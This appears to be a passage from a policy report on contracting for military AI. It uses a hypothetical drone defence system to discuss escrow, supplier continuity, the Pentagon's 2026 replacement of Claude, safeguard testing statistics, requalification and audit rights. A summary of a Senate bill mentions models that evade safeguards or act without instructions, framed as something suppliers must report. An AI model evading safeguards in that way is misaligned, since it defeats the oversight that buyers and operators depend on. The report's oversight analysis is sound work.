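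American defence contracts under the ordinary procurement rules include a disputes clause that requires the contractor to "proceed diligently" with the work until the dispute is resolved. Trope notes that commercial contracts seldom do this. The clause would prevent the integrator from stopping work over an unpaid invoice, but it doesn't bind the developer or oblige anyone to sign a new contract when the old one expires. The air force therefore needs exit duties that continue for some months after the contract ends.

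### Notice periods and overlapping access

The British directive JSP 936 provides for access to model weights, training data and evaluation code. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* objects that this access depends on the supplier's cooperation, so it offers no protection if the supplier fails, leaves the market or refuses. The paper proposes standard continuity terms for AI contracts above a set threshold, covering escrow, exit arrangements, step-in rights, a named successor and minimum notice before a supplier withdraws or materially changes a service. It does not suggest how long the notice should be.

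GSA's March 2026 draft clause would have required the contractor to make a "reasonable effort" to give the government access to a successor model alongside the old one before replacing or discontinuing the old one. This overlap would have lasted 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one, but the draft did not define "major" or "minor". The contractor would also have had to give 30 days' notice before adding or materially changing a company providing the AI. GSA has since revised the clause twice, so a drafter should check the current text before relying on these periods.

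A 30-day overlap between the old and new models may be enough to try out a new writing assistant, but not to replace the base model in a weapon. Suppose the recognition software firm needs 40 days to adapt the new model, the integrator needs 20 to install it, and the air force needs 45 to test it, for a total of 105 days. If the first attempt fails, 20 days for corrections and 45 for retesting bring the total to 170. With a 30-day overlap, the old model would become unavailable before the software firm had finished adapting the new one.

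The software firm therefore needs about 170 days from the developer, or it can't safely promise continuity to the integrator. During the overlap, the developer should also leave the old version and its settings unchanged. Otherwise the air force would be comparing the new model with one it never accepted.

### Testing escrow on the drone system

Under an escrow agreement, the supplier deposits the model and its supporting files with a neutral company, which releases them to the buyer when agreed events occur. Relying on insolvency alone as the trigger is risky, because American bankruptcy law generally overrides terms that change a company's contract rights merely because it has gone bankrupt, and a struggling supplier may stop answering calls months before it files. A better trigger is a failure with a clear date, such as 14 days without the support that the contract requires. The agreement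 should require release before any dispute over the trigger is settled, since the dispute could otherwise last longer than the emergency.

The recognition software firm can deposit only what it has the right to hand over. It needs the developer's permission to deposit the base model's weights, and the developer may well refuse, because the weights are worth far more than this contract. If the firm uses the model over the internet, it doesn't have the weights to deposit. Even a clause that favours the buyer can leave this gap. GSA's March draft would have given the government ownership of any customised model, while the supplier kept the base model. If the customisation consists of small adjustments to the base model's weights, it is useless without those weights.

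Suppose the developer does agree. The air force would still need everything in this table:

| Item | Why the air force needs it | Its condition after a year without updates |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the base model and the adaptation | They contain the results of training | They do not reflect drones that appeared after the deposit |
| Serving software | It loads the weights and runs images through them | It has known security holes |
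| Chips | A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, or at least two 80-gigabyte chips | Spares may be hard to buy |
| Configuration | Thresholds, label lists and camera settings affect what the system reports as a drone | It no longer matches any sensors that the air force has replaced |
| Evaluation data | Recorded tracks with known answers show whether the rebuilt system works like the accepted one | It includes none of the newer drones |
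| Skilled staff | Someone has to install, monitor and repair the system | The original engineers have other jobs |

The air force could use fewer chips by compressing the weights to half a byte each. They would then take up 35 gigabytes and fit on one chip. But compression changes some of the model's answers, so the compressed version would also have to pass the acceptance tests.

A deposited model becomes less useful as the enemy changes its drones. Suppose it recognises 95 per cent of drones at first, but only 60 per cent of drones of types that appear later, and the new types' share of drones near the base grows by 3 percentage points a month. After a year, the new types make up 36 per cent of the total, and the system misses about 18 per cent of all drones, up from 5 per cent.

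Retraining on recent recordings could recover some of this performance, but the air force needs permission to modify the model as well as the files. According to Trope, the Pentagon usually seeks rights to operate, maintain and install equipment and to train its users, and these do not normally cover upgrades. He cites a 2006 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that a lack of rights to technical data had limited the military's plans for sustaining aircraft such as the C-17 and F-22. The escrow agreement should therefore expressly allow the air force to modify the model and to hire another company to do so.

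CSIS would also put training data in escrow. That makes sense for the software firm's labelled pictures of drones and helicopters, but much less for the developer's vast general dataset, because the air force could hardly afford to train a new base model on it.

An untested deposit may be incomplete, so before the air force accepts the drone system, a team with no help from the software firm should rebuild it from the deposit on blank computers. The contract might allow five days for this and require the rebuilt system to give the same labels as the delivered system on at least 9,990 of 10,000 recorded tracks. The firm should renew the deposit after every accepted update, and the team should repeat the rebuild after major ones. The air force should treat even a deposit that passes as a way to gain a few months while it finds a replacement.

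### Step-in rights, successors and common interfaces

A step-in right lets the buyer temporarily take over a failing supplier's work, or appoint another company to do so. The air force might give notice of a serious failure, allow ten days to correct it, and then direct the supplier's staff and use its tools until service recovers. This could work at the recognition software firm if enough engineers stay. It won't work at the developer or the cloud company, because they serve many customers from the same machines and would not let an air force run them.

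A named successor is a company that agrees in advance to take over if the air force terminates the contract or the supplier gives notice of withdrawal. The air force should pay the successor to practise, for instance by running a day of recorded tracks twice a year, because a company that has never seen the software offers little more than a new tender would. The air force should also check which base model the successor uses. If both companies depend on the same developer, the arrangement does not protect against that developer's withdrawal.

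The air force has to plan for a change of supplier before it invites bids. *AI in defence*, an article from the law firm Hogan Lovells, warns that public procurement rules often limit changes to a contract after award. The tender should therefore set out the successor's role and its right to use the software.

Export tools let the buyer take out its data and settings in a usable form, and a common interface lets a different model receive the same inputs and return answers in the same format. The buyer should be able to use both at any time. CSIS wants suppliers to provide them along with the documentation needed to run the model elsewhere. GSA's March draft required exports in open formats, with enough structure for another system to reconstruct the relationships within the data. In the drone system, each camera recording would have to stay linked to its radar track, the software's label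 and any correction by the operator.

The March draft also required the contractor to delete government data and customised models when the contract ended, unless the government directed otherwise. An agency that ended the contract before exporting its data could have lost both. An exit clause should require the supplier to export everything and the buyer to confirm that it loads in another system before anyone deletes the original.

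A common interface makes a replacement model easier to connect, but the new model may still behave differently. A score of 90 per cent from one model may correspond to far more mistakes than the same score from another, so the integrator would have to set the thresholds again and the air force would have to retest the system.

### Open-weight models and government-hosted copies

An air force can avoid some of the trouble with escrow by having its own copy of the model from the start. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so the air force can download them and run the model on its own computers. The Pentagon uses at least one such model, Nvidia's Nemotron, according to Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar (Stan 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). The developer can't take back a copy the air force already has, but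 it doesn't owe the air force updates unless someone pays for them. An enemy can also download the same weights and use them to search for paint patterns that make the model mistake a drone for a bird.

With a government-hosted copy, the developer keeps the weights private but installs them on servers it doesn't control. Claude on Pentagon systems is an example. Anthropic told a court that it had no "kill switch" for it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). This protects the buyer from a sudden shutdown, but the developer can't see faults in service, so the buyer has to report them. The licence must also let the buyer keep running the copy after the contract ends, or the buyer could have a working model that it has no right to use.

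For the drone system, it would be sensible to use a government-hosted copy of the best available model, with an open-weight model on standby. The standby model could be somewhat less accurate, provided it had passed its own acceptance test and the operators had trained with it.

### The removal of Claude from Pentagon systems

When the US government excluded Claude in 2026 after the dispute over usage restrictions, it tested its own continuity arrangements. Escrow would not have helped, because the Pentagon already had working copies but its own order forbade it to use them.

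Hegseth's announcement of 27 February gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The Pentagon therefore depended on a company it had just called a security risk for continuity. Anthropic promised to help with a smooth transition, but a buyer shouldn't have to rely on a supplier's goodwill after a public quarrel.

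Replacing the model took most of the year. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). In early June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). On 10 September Under Secretary Emil Michael said the transition was about 90 per cent complete and that he expected it to finish by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

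The 180-day deadline, counted from early March, fell around the start of September, so the removal ran up to a month late. A federal court suspended some of the government's measures in late March, which may explain part of the delay. Seven months is quick for a change across so many classified systems, but it would be a very long time to leave an air base without drone recognition.

It is less clear how well the replacements work. Sankar said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude without any operational impact. Michael said that users of Maven Smart System, Palantir's command and control platform, liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. Both men have an interest in saying so, because Michael led the government's side of the dispute and Sankar's company sells the ability to switch between models. In those remarks, neither gave a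 cost or compared error rates before and after the change.

Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, but two of the reports they cite about the difficulty of removing Claude date from March. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, and attributed the difference to features those systems lacked, such as the ability to build agents. The Pentagon appears to have largely removed Claude, but it is unclear whether its forces are better or worse off.

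Users of the Maven Smart System can choose between models, and according to Michael, its work had moved "months" before September. That supports the case for common interfaces, although the Pentagon may simply have given Maven priority. But Palantir owns the platform, even though taxpayers funded its development, as Toh and Mullins point out. An air force that can change the model but not the platform therefore still depends on one company.

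Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. Keeping a standby model costs money because someone has to test and update it. But without one, a ban would leave the drone system in reduced defence, with four operators on shift at each base instead of one. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, so three more posts at each of twelve bases would require 180 extra people until the model was replaced.

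### When the supplier wants to suspend the system

A supplier may also interrupt service for a good reason. Suppose the recognition software firm discovers that its latest version mistakes one type of helicopter for a drone at dusk. The firm wants to suspend the software until it has a fix, but the base expects an attack that night.

Hogan Lovells describes a similar conflict in a fictional British purchase. A defence organisation hurriedly buys Raven Assist, a tool that sorts sensor data. The supplier forbids its use to select or guide lethal force, and may suspend the service if the customer breaks that rule. The tool's output then becomes one of several inputs to a decision about where to send a drone. Hogan Lovells warns that contracts awarded quickly may not settle what happens if such a tool becomes too important to suspend. This supplier wants to enforce its own policy, while the software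 firm wants to prevent an accident, but in both cases the customer could lose the system when it needs it most.

A right to suspend the system at once would protect the helicopters, but the supplier couldn't use it well because only the air force can estimate the threat of a drone attack. Suppose the fault causes one wrong launch in every 200 passes by this type of helicopter, two pass each day, and the correction will take five days. The supplier knows the error rate, so it can work out that leaving the system on carries about a 5 per cent chance of a wrong launch. The chance of a drone attack during those five days might be 1 per cent at a quiet base and 90 per cent near the front.

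An American supplier has another reason to be wary of such a right, because the Pentagon could treat it as a supply-chain risk under the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

If the contract instead forbids any suspension and requires only a warning, people who know the threat decide whether to keep using the system. But the warning may arrive late, or nobody may act on it. GSA's March draft let the government suspend use over performance problems and gave contractors seven days to report changes that materially weakened a system's safeguards. At a base with ten aircraft passes a day, 70 passes could occur before a report was due. A weapons contract needs a much shorter deadline and a default action if nobody responds to the warning.

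The parties can usually find something between full service and none. In this case the air force could require human approval at dusk for any track of roughly helicopter size, and leave the rest of the system alone. A clause for the drone system might read:

> If the supplier finds a fault that could cause death or injury, it shall telephone the buyer's duty safety officer within one hour and recommend a restriction. Only that officer may suspend the system. If the officer does not decide within four hours, the shift supervisor shall require human approval for every launch until the officer decides. The supplier shall continue to support the system while correcting the fault. The supplier may disconnect its own servers at once if it has evidence that an intruder controls them.

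The officer should record the decision and the reasons. A supplier that gave a full and timely warning shouldn't be liable if the buyer carries on and the fault then causes an accident. Without that protection, the supplier's lawyers will press for a right to suspend. The last sentence of the clause covers a case where waiting for permission could help the enemy. That sentence is acceptable only if the base can keep running without the supplier's servers, which the air force should confirm by disconnecting them during the acceptance test.

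## Evidence that the safeguards work

The air force has to find out whether the drone defence system it receives has any override, fail-safes and standby model the contract requires, and whether they work. The suppliers know the most about this, but they also stand to gain the most from a favourable answer, so the contract should specify what evidence they hand over and which tests the air force runs itself.

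### What each kind of evidence can prove

After the Pentagon made its 2025 awards to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, a reporter asked how it had vetted their models. A defence official said the department was "exercising risk management practices" and declined to elaborate, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. Anthropic cited "rigorous safety testing", good results on public leaderboards and certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The other three companies did not respond.

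Anthropic's answer was the fullest, but a buyer could not learn from it how often a model makes a particular mistake in a particular military task. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company organises its work on AI, including how it assigns responsibilities and assesses risks. A company can do this well and still sell a detector that mistakes helicopters for drones.

| Evidence | Example for the drone system | What it can show | What it leaves open |
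|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's statement | The integrator writes that it has "rigorously tested" the launch block | The integrator stands behind the claim, if the contract includes it | Whether the claim is true |
| Documents | A model card, a system card, a security certificate | The product's purpose, its known limits and the supplier's procedures | Whether the delivered version behaves as described |
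| Supplier's test results | Failures counted over 3,000 recorded tracks | How that version performed on those tracks | Whether the supplier chose easy tracks or trained the model on them |
| Safety case | An argument that wrong launches are rare enough, with evidence for each step | How the separate safeguards work together | Hazards that its writers overlooked |
| Buyer's tests | Air force testers use tracks that the integrator has never seen | Performance in conditions that the buyer chose | Conditions that nobody tested |

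A model card is a short document on a single model's purpose, performance and limits. A system card covers the same points for the whole product built around the model. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* describes a system card template that covers legal, supply chain, performance, security and ethical matters. The drone system needs both, because a card for the recognition model would not cover the launcher.

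A safety case can use all the other kinds of evidence, but its value depends on how critically the buyer reads it. Powell and Oswald (2024), who propose a similar "assurance case" for British intelligence agencies, warn that the process can easily become rubber-stamping if buyers don't scrutinise it. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, notes that AI can create safety risks that are hard to quantify, and wants the safety case to reflect that uncertainty. If the integrator's safety case gives the risk of a wrong launch as a single figure with no range, the air force should ask where the figure came from.

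Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that confidence in a model requires both the company's internal test results and the government's ability to run its own tests. The government can use the company's results to decide where to look for faults, and its own tests to check whether the company left any out.

### How many trials are enough

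Take the fail-safe that requires human approval when the radar and camera disagree about an object. Suppose the air force wants it to fail less than once in 1,000 uses. In each trial, testers feed the system one recorded disagreement and count a launch without approval as a failure.

If the true failure rate were one in 1,000, the chance of passing *n* independent trials in a row would be 0.999 to the power *n*. The air force wants a system this poor to have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the whole test, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999, or about 2,995. About 3,000 trials without a failure therefore give 95 per cent confidence. For other failure rates, the number of trials needed is about 3 divided by the rate, such as 30,000 for one in 10,000. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

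With one failure in 3,000 trials, the observed failure rate would be a third of the permitted rate, but the air force could be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about one in 630. To show a rate below one in 1,000 with the same confidence, it would need about 4,750 trials in total, with no further failures.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing for a system that fails once in 3,000 uses |
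|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 37% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 53% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 65% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 74% |

The last column shows why a good supplier might prefer a longer test. A system that fails once in 3,000 uses fails a third as often as the contract allows, but it would probably not pass the shortest test.

The parties have to choose a row before testing starts. If the integrator could begin with 3,000 trials and move down a row after each failure, a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have about an 11 per cent chance of passing at some point, instead of 5 per cent. If the integrator wants to discount a failure because its engineers have fixed the fault, the test has to start again, because the earlier successes came from a different version of the software.

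Trials in the wrong conditions can be worse than no trials, because they give false confidence. Suppose the fail-safe fails once in 10,000 uses in dry weather but once in 50 in heavy rain, and a tenth of its uses occur in heavy rain. It then fails about once in 480 uses overall, twice the limit. If the integrator ran all 3,000 trials in dry weather, it would still have about a 74 per cent chance of passing without a failure. The contract should therefore set the mix of weather, light and aircraft types, and the air force should draw the tracks at random from that mix.

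The trials must also be independent. An integrator could cut 3,000 trials from just 30 flights, but 100 clips of the same helicopter under the same sky tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between clips from the same flight is 0.1, a standard statistical correction makes the 3,000 trials equivalent to about 275 independent ones. Even if the system passes every trial, the result shows only that its failure rate is below about one in 90.

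One computer can replay 3,000 recordings in about 33 hours, at 40 seconds each. Live flights are expensive, and 60 without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below one in 20. Their main use is to check that the replays are realistic, so the air force should fly some of the recorded situations again and compare the results. The British directive JSP 936 requires projects to analyse and mitigate any differences between the test environment and the operational system.

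### The British risk ratings

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Pt 1* (2024) requires an ethical risk rating for every use of AI, and the rating determines who must approve that use. The service or organisation running the project decides on minor and moderate risks. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the Investments Approvals Committee. Severe and critical risks go to the ministry's second permanent secretary, one of its most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. AI that contributes to physical attacks, as in the drone system, also merits "special attention" and may need referral to the ministry's central AI policy unit.

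The rating measures residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. A project could therefore get a lower rating, and a more junior approver, by counting a fail-safe that nobody has tested. Officials can prevent this by counting only safeguards that have passed their tests. Until the drone system's fail-safe passes, they should rate the system as if the fail-safe did not exist.

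JSP 936 also sets several duties concerning evidence. Projects must:

- define performance targets and demonstrate them with a level of confidence that matches the risk
- test across all the conditions the AI is designed for, including their boundaries and realistic edge cases
- keep the data for final verification separate from the training data
- document where training and test data came from
- require suppliers to show that they are competent to deliver the product
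- require suppliers that build on third-party software to explain why it does not undermine confidence in the result

These duties are sensible, but JSP 936 lets each project set the level of confidence required. CSIS recommends that the Defence AI Centre, which supports AI projects across the ministry, publish the minimum evidence required for each of the five risk ratings. For instance, the Centre might require 300 trials without a failure for a moderate risk and 4,600 for a severe one. Suppliers could then price the work before bidding.

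When AI replaces an existing method, the UK Ministry of Defence allows a project to argue that the risk is no greater than before. If soldiers with binoculars misidentify one aircraft in 500, a detector with the same error rate might qualify. But the comparison has to include what happens after a mistake, because a soldier who is unsure can keep watching, while the drone system in supervision mode launches an interceptor.

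### The gap between the framework and the contract

The Defence AI Centre has turned parts of the directive into working documents. According to CSIS, the centre's assurance framework provides a model card template now in use across UK defence, a risk assessment process that follows the five ratings, and guidance on the questions assessors should ask. The centre also published a handbook for practitioners in 2026. In *AI and Defence*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, Whittaker explains that the handbook adds system cards because model cards alone don't give enough context, and that it treats assurance as a continuing cycle. Its material on law, ethics and governance was still in development when Whittaker wrote.

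Little of this has reached the contracts. The directive requires monitoring "at an appropriate rate" and continued assurance whenever a model changes, but CSIS found that these duties had not yet become concrete contract terms. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the directive's first year, also notes that the ministry's organisations see a "pressing need for more consistent contract terms" and for qualified staff. It says that buyers "can" use model cards and supplier questionnaires, so their use is optional.

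CSIS proposes that suppliers on the ministry's three-month fast track provide evidence at every stage of the contract, in proportion to the risk. For the drone system, a clause could read:

> With each delivery, the supplier shall provide an updated model card and system card, the results of every test in the schedule (including failures), and whatever the buyer needs to repeat those tests. The buyer may repeat any test and add its own. Payment is due when the system passes.

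Without a requirement to report failures, a supplier could run a test five times and report only the best result. Paying later also gives the air force some protection if the set of cards arrives incomplete.

### The AI Model Arena

The ministry has built a platform to compare AI models before it signs a contract. The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* announced the platform in November 2025, and it went live in March 2026. Developed with the British company Advai, it can test up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. A ministry spokesperson told DSEI Gateway that every supplier gets the same problem and that the platform automatically scores the results against the same criteria.

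In September 2026, for example, the UK Ministry of Defence opened a competition for computer vision for a swarm of autonomous drones on land. According to the tender notice, *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, the ministry would judge bidders on how well their models detected military objects rather than on written proposals alone. Stage 1 was to last just under four weeks. Suppliers that progressed would then spend about two weeks working with military users on more representative data, and a third stage would follow in early 2027.

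The Arena provides better evidence than a brochure and costs a small company much less than a full trial. But it is for shortlisting models, and the Defence AI Centre itself expects more comprehensive testing before deployment. The Centre's claim that the Arena will ultimately give the same insight as more intensive reviews is therefore hard to accept. The Arena could test the drone system's recognition software, but not its launcher, override or operators. Hogan Lovells argues that testing before deployment can't settle the problems that arise once several users depend on a tool and its output gets closer to operational decisions.

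Suppliers also receive feedback and improve their models between rounds. This is useful, but a model can become good at the Arena's images without improving much elsewhere, so the ministry should hold back some images for a final test. CSIS adds that the Arena lacks permanent status and that there is not yet a defined process for using its results in monitoring after deployment. A contract can provide one by recording the winning model's Arena scores as a baseline and requiring the supplier to repeat the test after each update.

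### Documents and benchmarks in the GSA drafts

GSA's March 2026 draft clause would have given the government two sources of evidence. Paragraph (e)(6) would have required contractors to supply documents on request, including system cards, known limitations, performance metrics and an explanation of how the AI reaches decisions. Paragraph (i)(2) would have let the government run its own automated tests at any time.

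The paragraph on documents covers only "existing commercial documentation or disclosures". If a supplier has never tested its model on military aircraft, it has no test results to hand over and no clear duty to produce any. The June revision let suppliers withhold trade secrets. A supplier can write a good system card without revealing any, but it might have used that revision to refuse to hand over its test data. An air force that needs particular evidence should therefore list it in the contract and require the supplier to create it.

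The right to run benchmarks is stronger because it applies to the product as government users receive it. GSA would have required contractors to provide the tools for automated testing, and the government could have kept its questions and methods secret. Secrecy stops a supplier from training the model on the test, but it also makes a bad result hard to dispute or correct. The June draft kept the undisclosed benchmarks, according to Alston & Bird. But Crowell & Moring explain that the government would have had to give written notice, with enough information for the contractor to understand the finding, before it could terminate a contract for breach of its "unbiased AI" principles and charge the contractor for removing the system.

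Neither paragraph in the March draft set a pass mark, so the government's right to suspend a poorly performing system had no clear threshold. The air force could adopt the draft's right to test the live product with secret material and add a pass mark. It could publish the conditions and the pass mark, keep the tracks secret, and show the integrator any track on which the system failed. It would then replace those tracks before the next test.

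### Which requirements should exclude a bidder

Independent testing should be a condition of entry to a tender, for the same reason that auditability should. If a tender gives 40 marks out of 100 for price and 10 for evidence, a bidder that refuses all independent testing loses at most 10 marks, which it might recover by charging less.

For the drone system, a bid should fail if the supplier refuses to:

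- let the air force test the delivered version with its own data
- report all results from the agreed tests
- meet the minimum performance for each safeguard
- support legal reviews
- notify the air force of changes to the model

Marks make more sense where the minimum is acceptable but higher quality has value. The air force might award them for a lower error rate than the contract requires, good performance in a wider range of weather, clearer explanations for operators, or faster retesting after an update.

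Certificate requirements need more care. Requiring ISO/IEC 42001 from every bidder could exclude a small firm with the best detector, while proving little about the remaining detectors. A basic security certificate is easier to justify, because a supplier with poor security could let an enemy tamper with the model. CSIS notes that the ministry already requires one, Cyber Essentials, for some contracts, and suggests a similar scheme for AI assurance with extra requirements for defence. An AI assurance certificate could reduce repeated checks on a supplier's procedures, but the air force would still have to test the drone system.

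### What legal reviewers need from the supplier

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined it to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews of new weapons. Reviewers consider, among other things, whether users can direct the weapon at a specific military target. Fairly simple accuracy measurements can settle this for a rifle, but for the drone system it depends on how often the software confuses crewed aircraft with drones, and most of that evidence belongs to the integrator and the software firm.

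The reviewers need error rates for each type of aircraft and each kind of weather, because an average could hide a serious problem with one type of helicopter. They also need to know which conditions the supplier left untested and what the software does on its own. JSP 936 requires an analysis of how functions are divided between people and the AI, partly as evidence for these reviews. The supplier's engineers will have to contribute much of that analysis.

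Reviewers may approve the system only with conditions, such as limiting supervision mode to times when the airspace is closed to civilian aircraft. If they set such a condition after the air force has accepted and paid for the system, the air force may have bought a mode it can rarely use. The contract should therefore require the supplier to deliver the evidence at least 60 days before the acceptance test and to answer the reviewers' questions within ten working days. It should also require the supplier to report any later finding that contradicts the evidence, since the reviewers may need to reconsider their decision.

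### Requalification after an update

An acceptance test applies to one version of a system in one set of conditions, so the system should be requalified when either changes. Repeating every test is safest, but fully testing a new base model in the drone system takes 45 days. If the software firm updated its model every month, the air force would need 540 days of testing a year. According to CSIS, the European Defence Agency also noted in 2025 that military AI needs updates too quickly for a full qualification each time.

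CSIS would create a faster route for routine updates, such as retraining on new data from the same operating conditions. Material changes, such as a different model architecture or a new operating environment, would still need full requalification. For the drone system, the division might look like this:

| Change | Tests before use |
|---|---|
| New operating system or processor, same model | Override and fail-safe tests, plus a replay of the accepted tracks |
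| Retraining on recent recordings from the same bases | The same tests, plus new drone types and a short trial with operators |
| New base model or sensor | The full acceptance test and a check by the legal reviewers |
| Move to a base with different weather or air traffic | Tests in the new conditions, even if the software is unchanged |

A retrained model needs tests on old drone types as well as new ones. Retraining can make a model lose abilities it had before (catastrophic forgetting), and JSP 936 requires projects to check for this. Testers should compare each update with the last version that passed the full test, as well as with the version it replaces. If each monthly update is allowed to lose half a percentage point of accuracy against the previous one, ten updates could lose five points without anyone ordering a full test.

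A system may need retraining because operating conditions have changed, even if its software has not. CSIS wants contracts to set triggers for considering retraining, such as falling performance, operators' incident reports or a change in the operating environment. For the drone system, the trigger might be a miss rate above 8 per cent in any month, with a decision on retraining due within five days. The air force can measure the miss rate only if the system keeps suitable records.

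The supplier should describe each change but shouldn't decide which tests it needs, because the supplier gains from calling a major update routine. CSIS sensibly proposes that the Defence AI Centre publish the criteria and that the programme's technical and assurance authority approve the faster route. Its proposal to give routine retraining decisions to the Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO) is less convincing. Each ministry organisation has one such officer, and the UK Ministry of Defence describes the role as strategic, with no responsibility for technical delivery or for assuring individual systems. The drone programme's technical authority is better placed to judge whether last month's recordings justify a new version.

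The contract also needs to settle who pays for requalification. If a full requalification cost £400,000 and a routine one £30,000, twelve full tests a year would cost £4.8 million, while two full and ten routine tests would cost £1.1 million. CSIS recommends reserving money for monitoring, retraining and updates when the contract begins. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of a Pentagon toolkit, similarly asks whether the buyer and vendor have budgeted for updating documents and retraining models. A fair rule would have the air force pay for tests of changes it requests or needs because the enemy has adapted. The supplier would pay for tests of changes it makes for its own convenience and for any retest after a failure.

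### American test capacity and the October 2026 Senate bill

A right to test is of little use if the buyer lacks the staff to do it. Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 to check weapons independently of the officials buying them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 staff, about half its previous size. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told DefenseScoop that the cut signalled faster adoption of AI without the rigorous processes in place since the 1980s. If the Pentagon's proposed budget cut and the Senate committee's wider testing duty both went ahead, the office would have to do more testing with less money.

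The demand for testing is growing. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put advanced AI on its classified networks. The individual military services have their own testers, so a smaller central office doesn't leave every system untested, but it does weaken an independent check on those testers, who may be under pressure to approve a popular programme. Hiring outside specialists would partly remedy this. CSIS suggests that the British ministry buy assurance directly from accredited companies, separately from the AI. The air force, rather than the integrator, should choose and pay the specialists.

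Congress is also considering a duty on the largest suppliers to report problems. According to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act in October. It would give the secretary of defence 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to further conditions. These companies would have to:

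- disclose their security practices, who has access to model weights, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without instructions
- certify at least every 90 days that the information remains accurate and complete
- report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovery
- report material vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem is material

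The disclosures would give the Pentagon information that buyers rarely get from a model card, especially about how models behave when they go wrong. But the bill is mainly about security, and a company could report everything accurately while its model still mislabelled helicopters. The seven-day limit starts only when the company finds that a problem is material, so a slow internal investigation could delay the report for weeks. A contract for the drone system should start the limit when the behaviour is first observed and let the air force judge whether it matters. The software firm would probably fall below the bill's $100 million threshold anyway.

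### The case for speed

Testing delays the use of new systems, which can be a disadvantage in war. The UK government's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) states that AI capabilities double every four months and cites their effect on the battlefield in Ukraine. At that rate, capabilities would double three times while a model spent a year in qualification. The Ministry of Defence's report on responsible AI warns against fielding systems too late as well as too soon.

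The harm from delaying an update to test it depends on how many drones a base faces. Suppose an update would reduce the share of drones that the system misses by 2 percentage points. At a base facing 200 drones a month, a 45-day test would let through about six drones that the new version would have stopped. At a base facing two a month, the expected number would be 0.06. A commander near the front has good reason to object to a testing schedule written for a base that faces few drones.

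General progress in AI is a weak reason to skip tests. A model that writes better software may not be better at distinguishing a small helicopter from a drone, and only a test can show whether it is. Calling a deployment experimental does not remove the danger either. Khlaaf argued that even prototypes can expose sensitive military data, and that small errors in administrative work can accumulate until they affect intelligence or operational decisions.

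Much of the delay is also avoidable. Computers can replay thousands of tracks in a day or two, and the air force can prepare its data and book its operators before an update arrives. If a routine update took two days to test instead of 45, the delay would let through an average of about 0.3 drones at the busy base. Slow testing often results from poor preparation, which a contract can address by setting deadlines for both sides.

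For real emergencies, JSP 936 allows projects to tailor requirements they cannot meet, provided that they assess and manage the additional risk. The contract could apply the same idea to updates:

> In an emergency, the buyer's commander may use an update that has passed the override and fail-safe tests but has not completed the others. The update may run only at named bases, in approval mode, for up to 14 days. The supplier shall keep the last accepted version ready for immediate use.

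Approval mode limits the harm from an untested recognition model, but one operator still has time for only about three drones. If ten arrive together, the commander may have to choose between the new version in approval mode and the old version in supervision mode. The air force should test both against a simulated mass attack before it sends the update to the base.

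## Logs and audit rights

Acceptance tests show how the drone defence system performed before the air force began to rely on it. Once the system is in service, most of the evidence comes from its logs, the records it makes automatically as it runs. An audit right lets the buyer inspect a supplier's records, systems or premises. If the contract grants only "a right to audit", the parties may later disagree about which activities that includes.

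### Four kinds of audit

A cost audit checks whether the supplier's charges are justified. A compliance audit checks whether the supplier did what it promised, such as giving notice of model changes. A technical audit examines the system, for instance by replaying recorded tracks through the model. An incident investigation reconstructs a single event.

| Kind | Question for the drone system | US defence terms | UK defence terms |
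|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | Did the integrator incur the costs it charged for? | Audit and Records—Negotiation (FAR 52.215-2) | Single Source Contract Regulations 2014, for larger contracts awarded without competition |
| Compliance | Did it report every change of model? | Duties on particular subjects, such as cybersecurity assessments | DEFCON 609 on records, DEFCON 608 on access to premises |
| Technical system | Does the launch block still work? | Inspection clauses such as FAR 52.246-2, mainly before acceptance | DEFCON 608 and quality assurance conditions |
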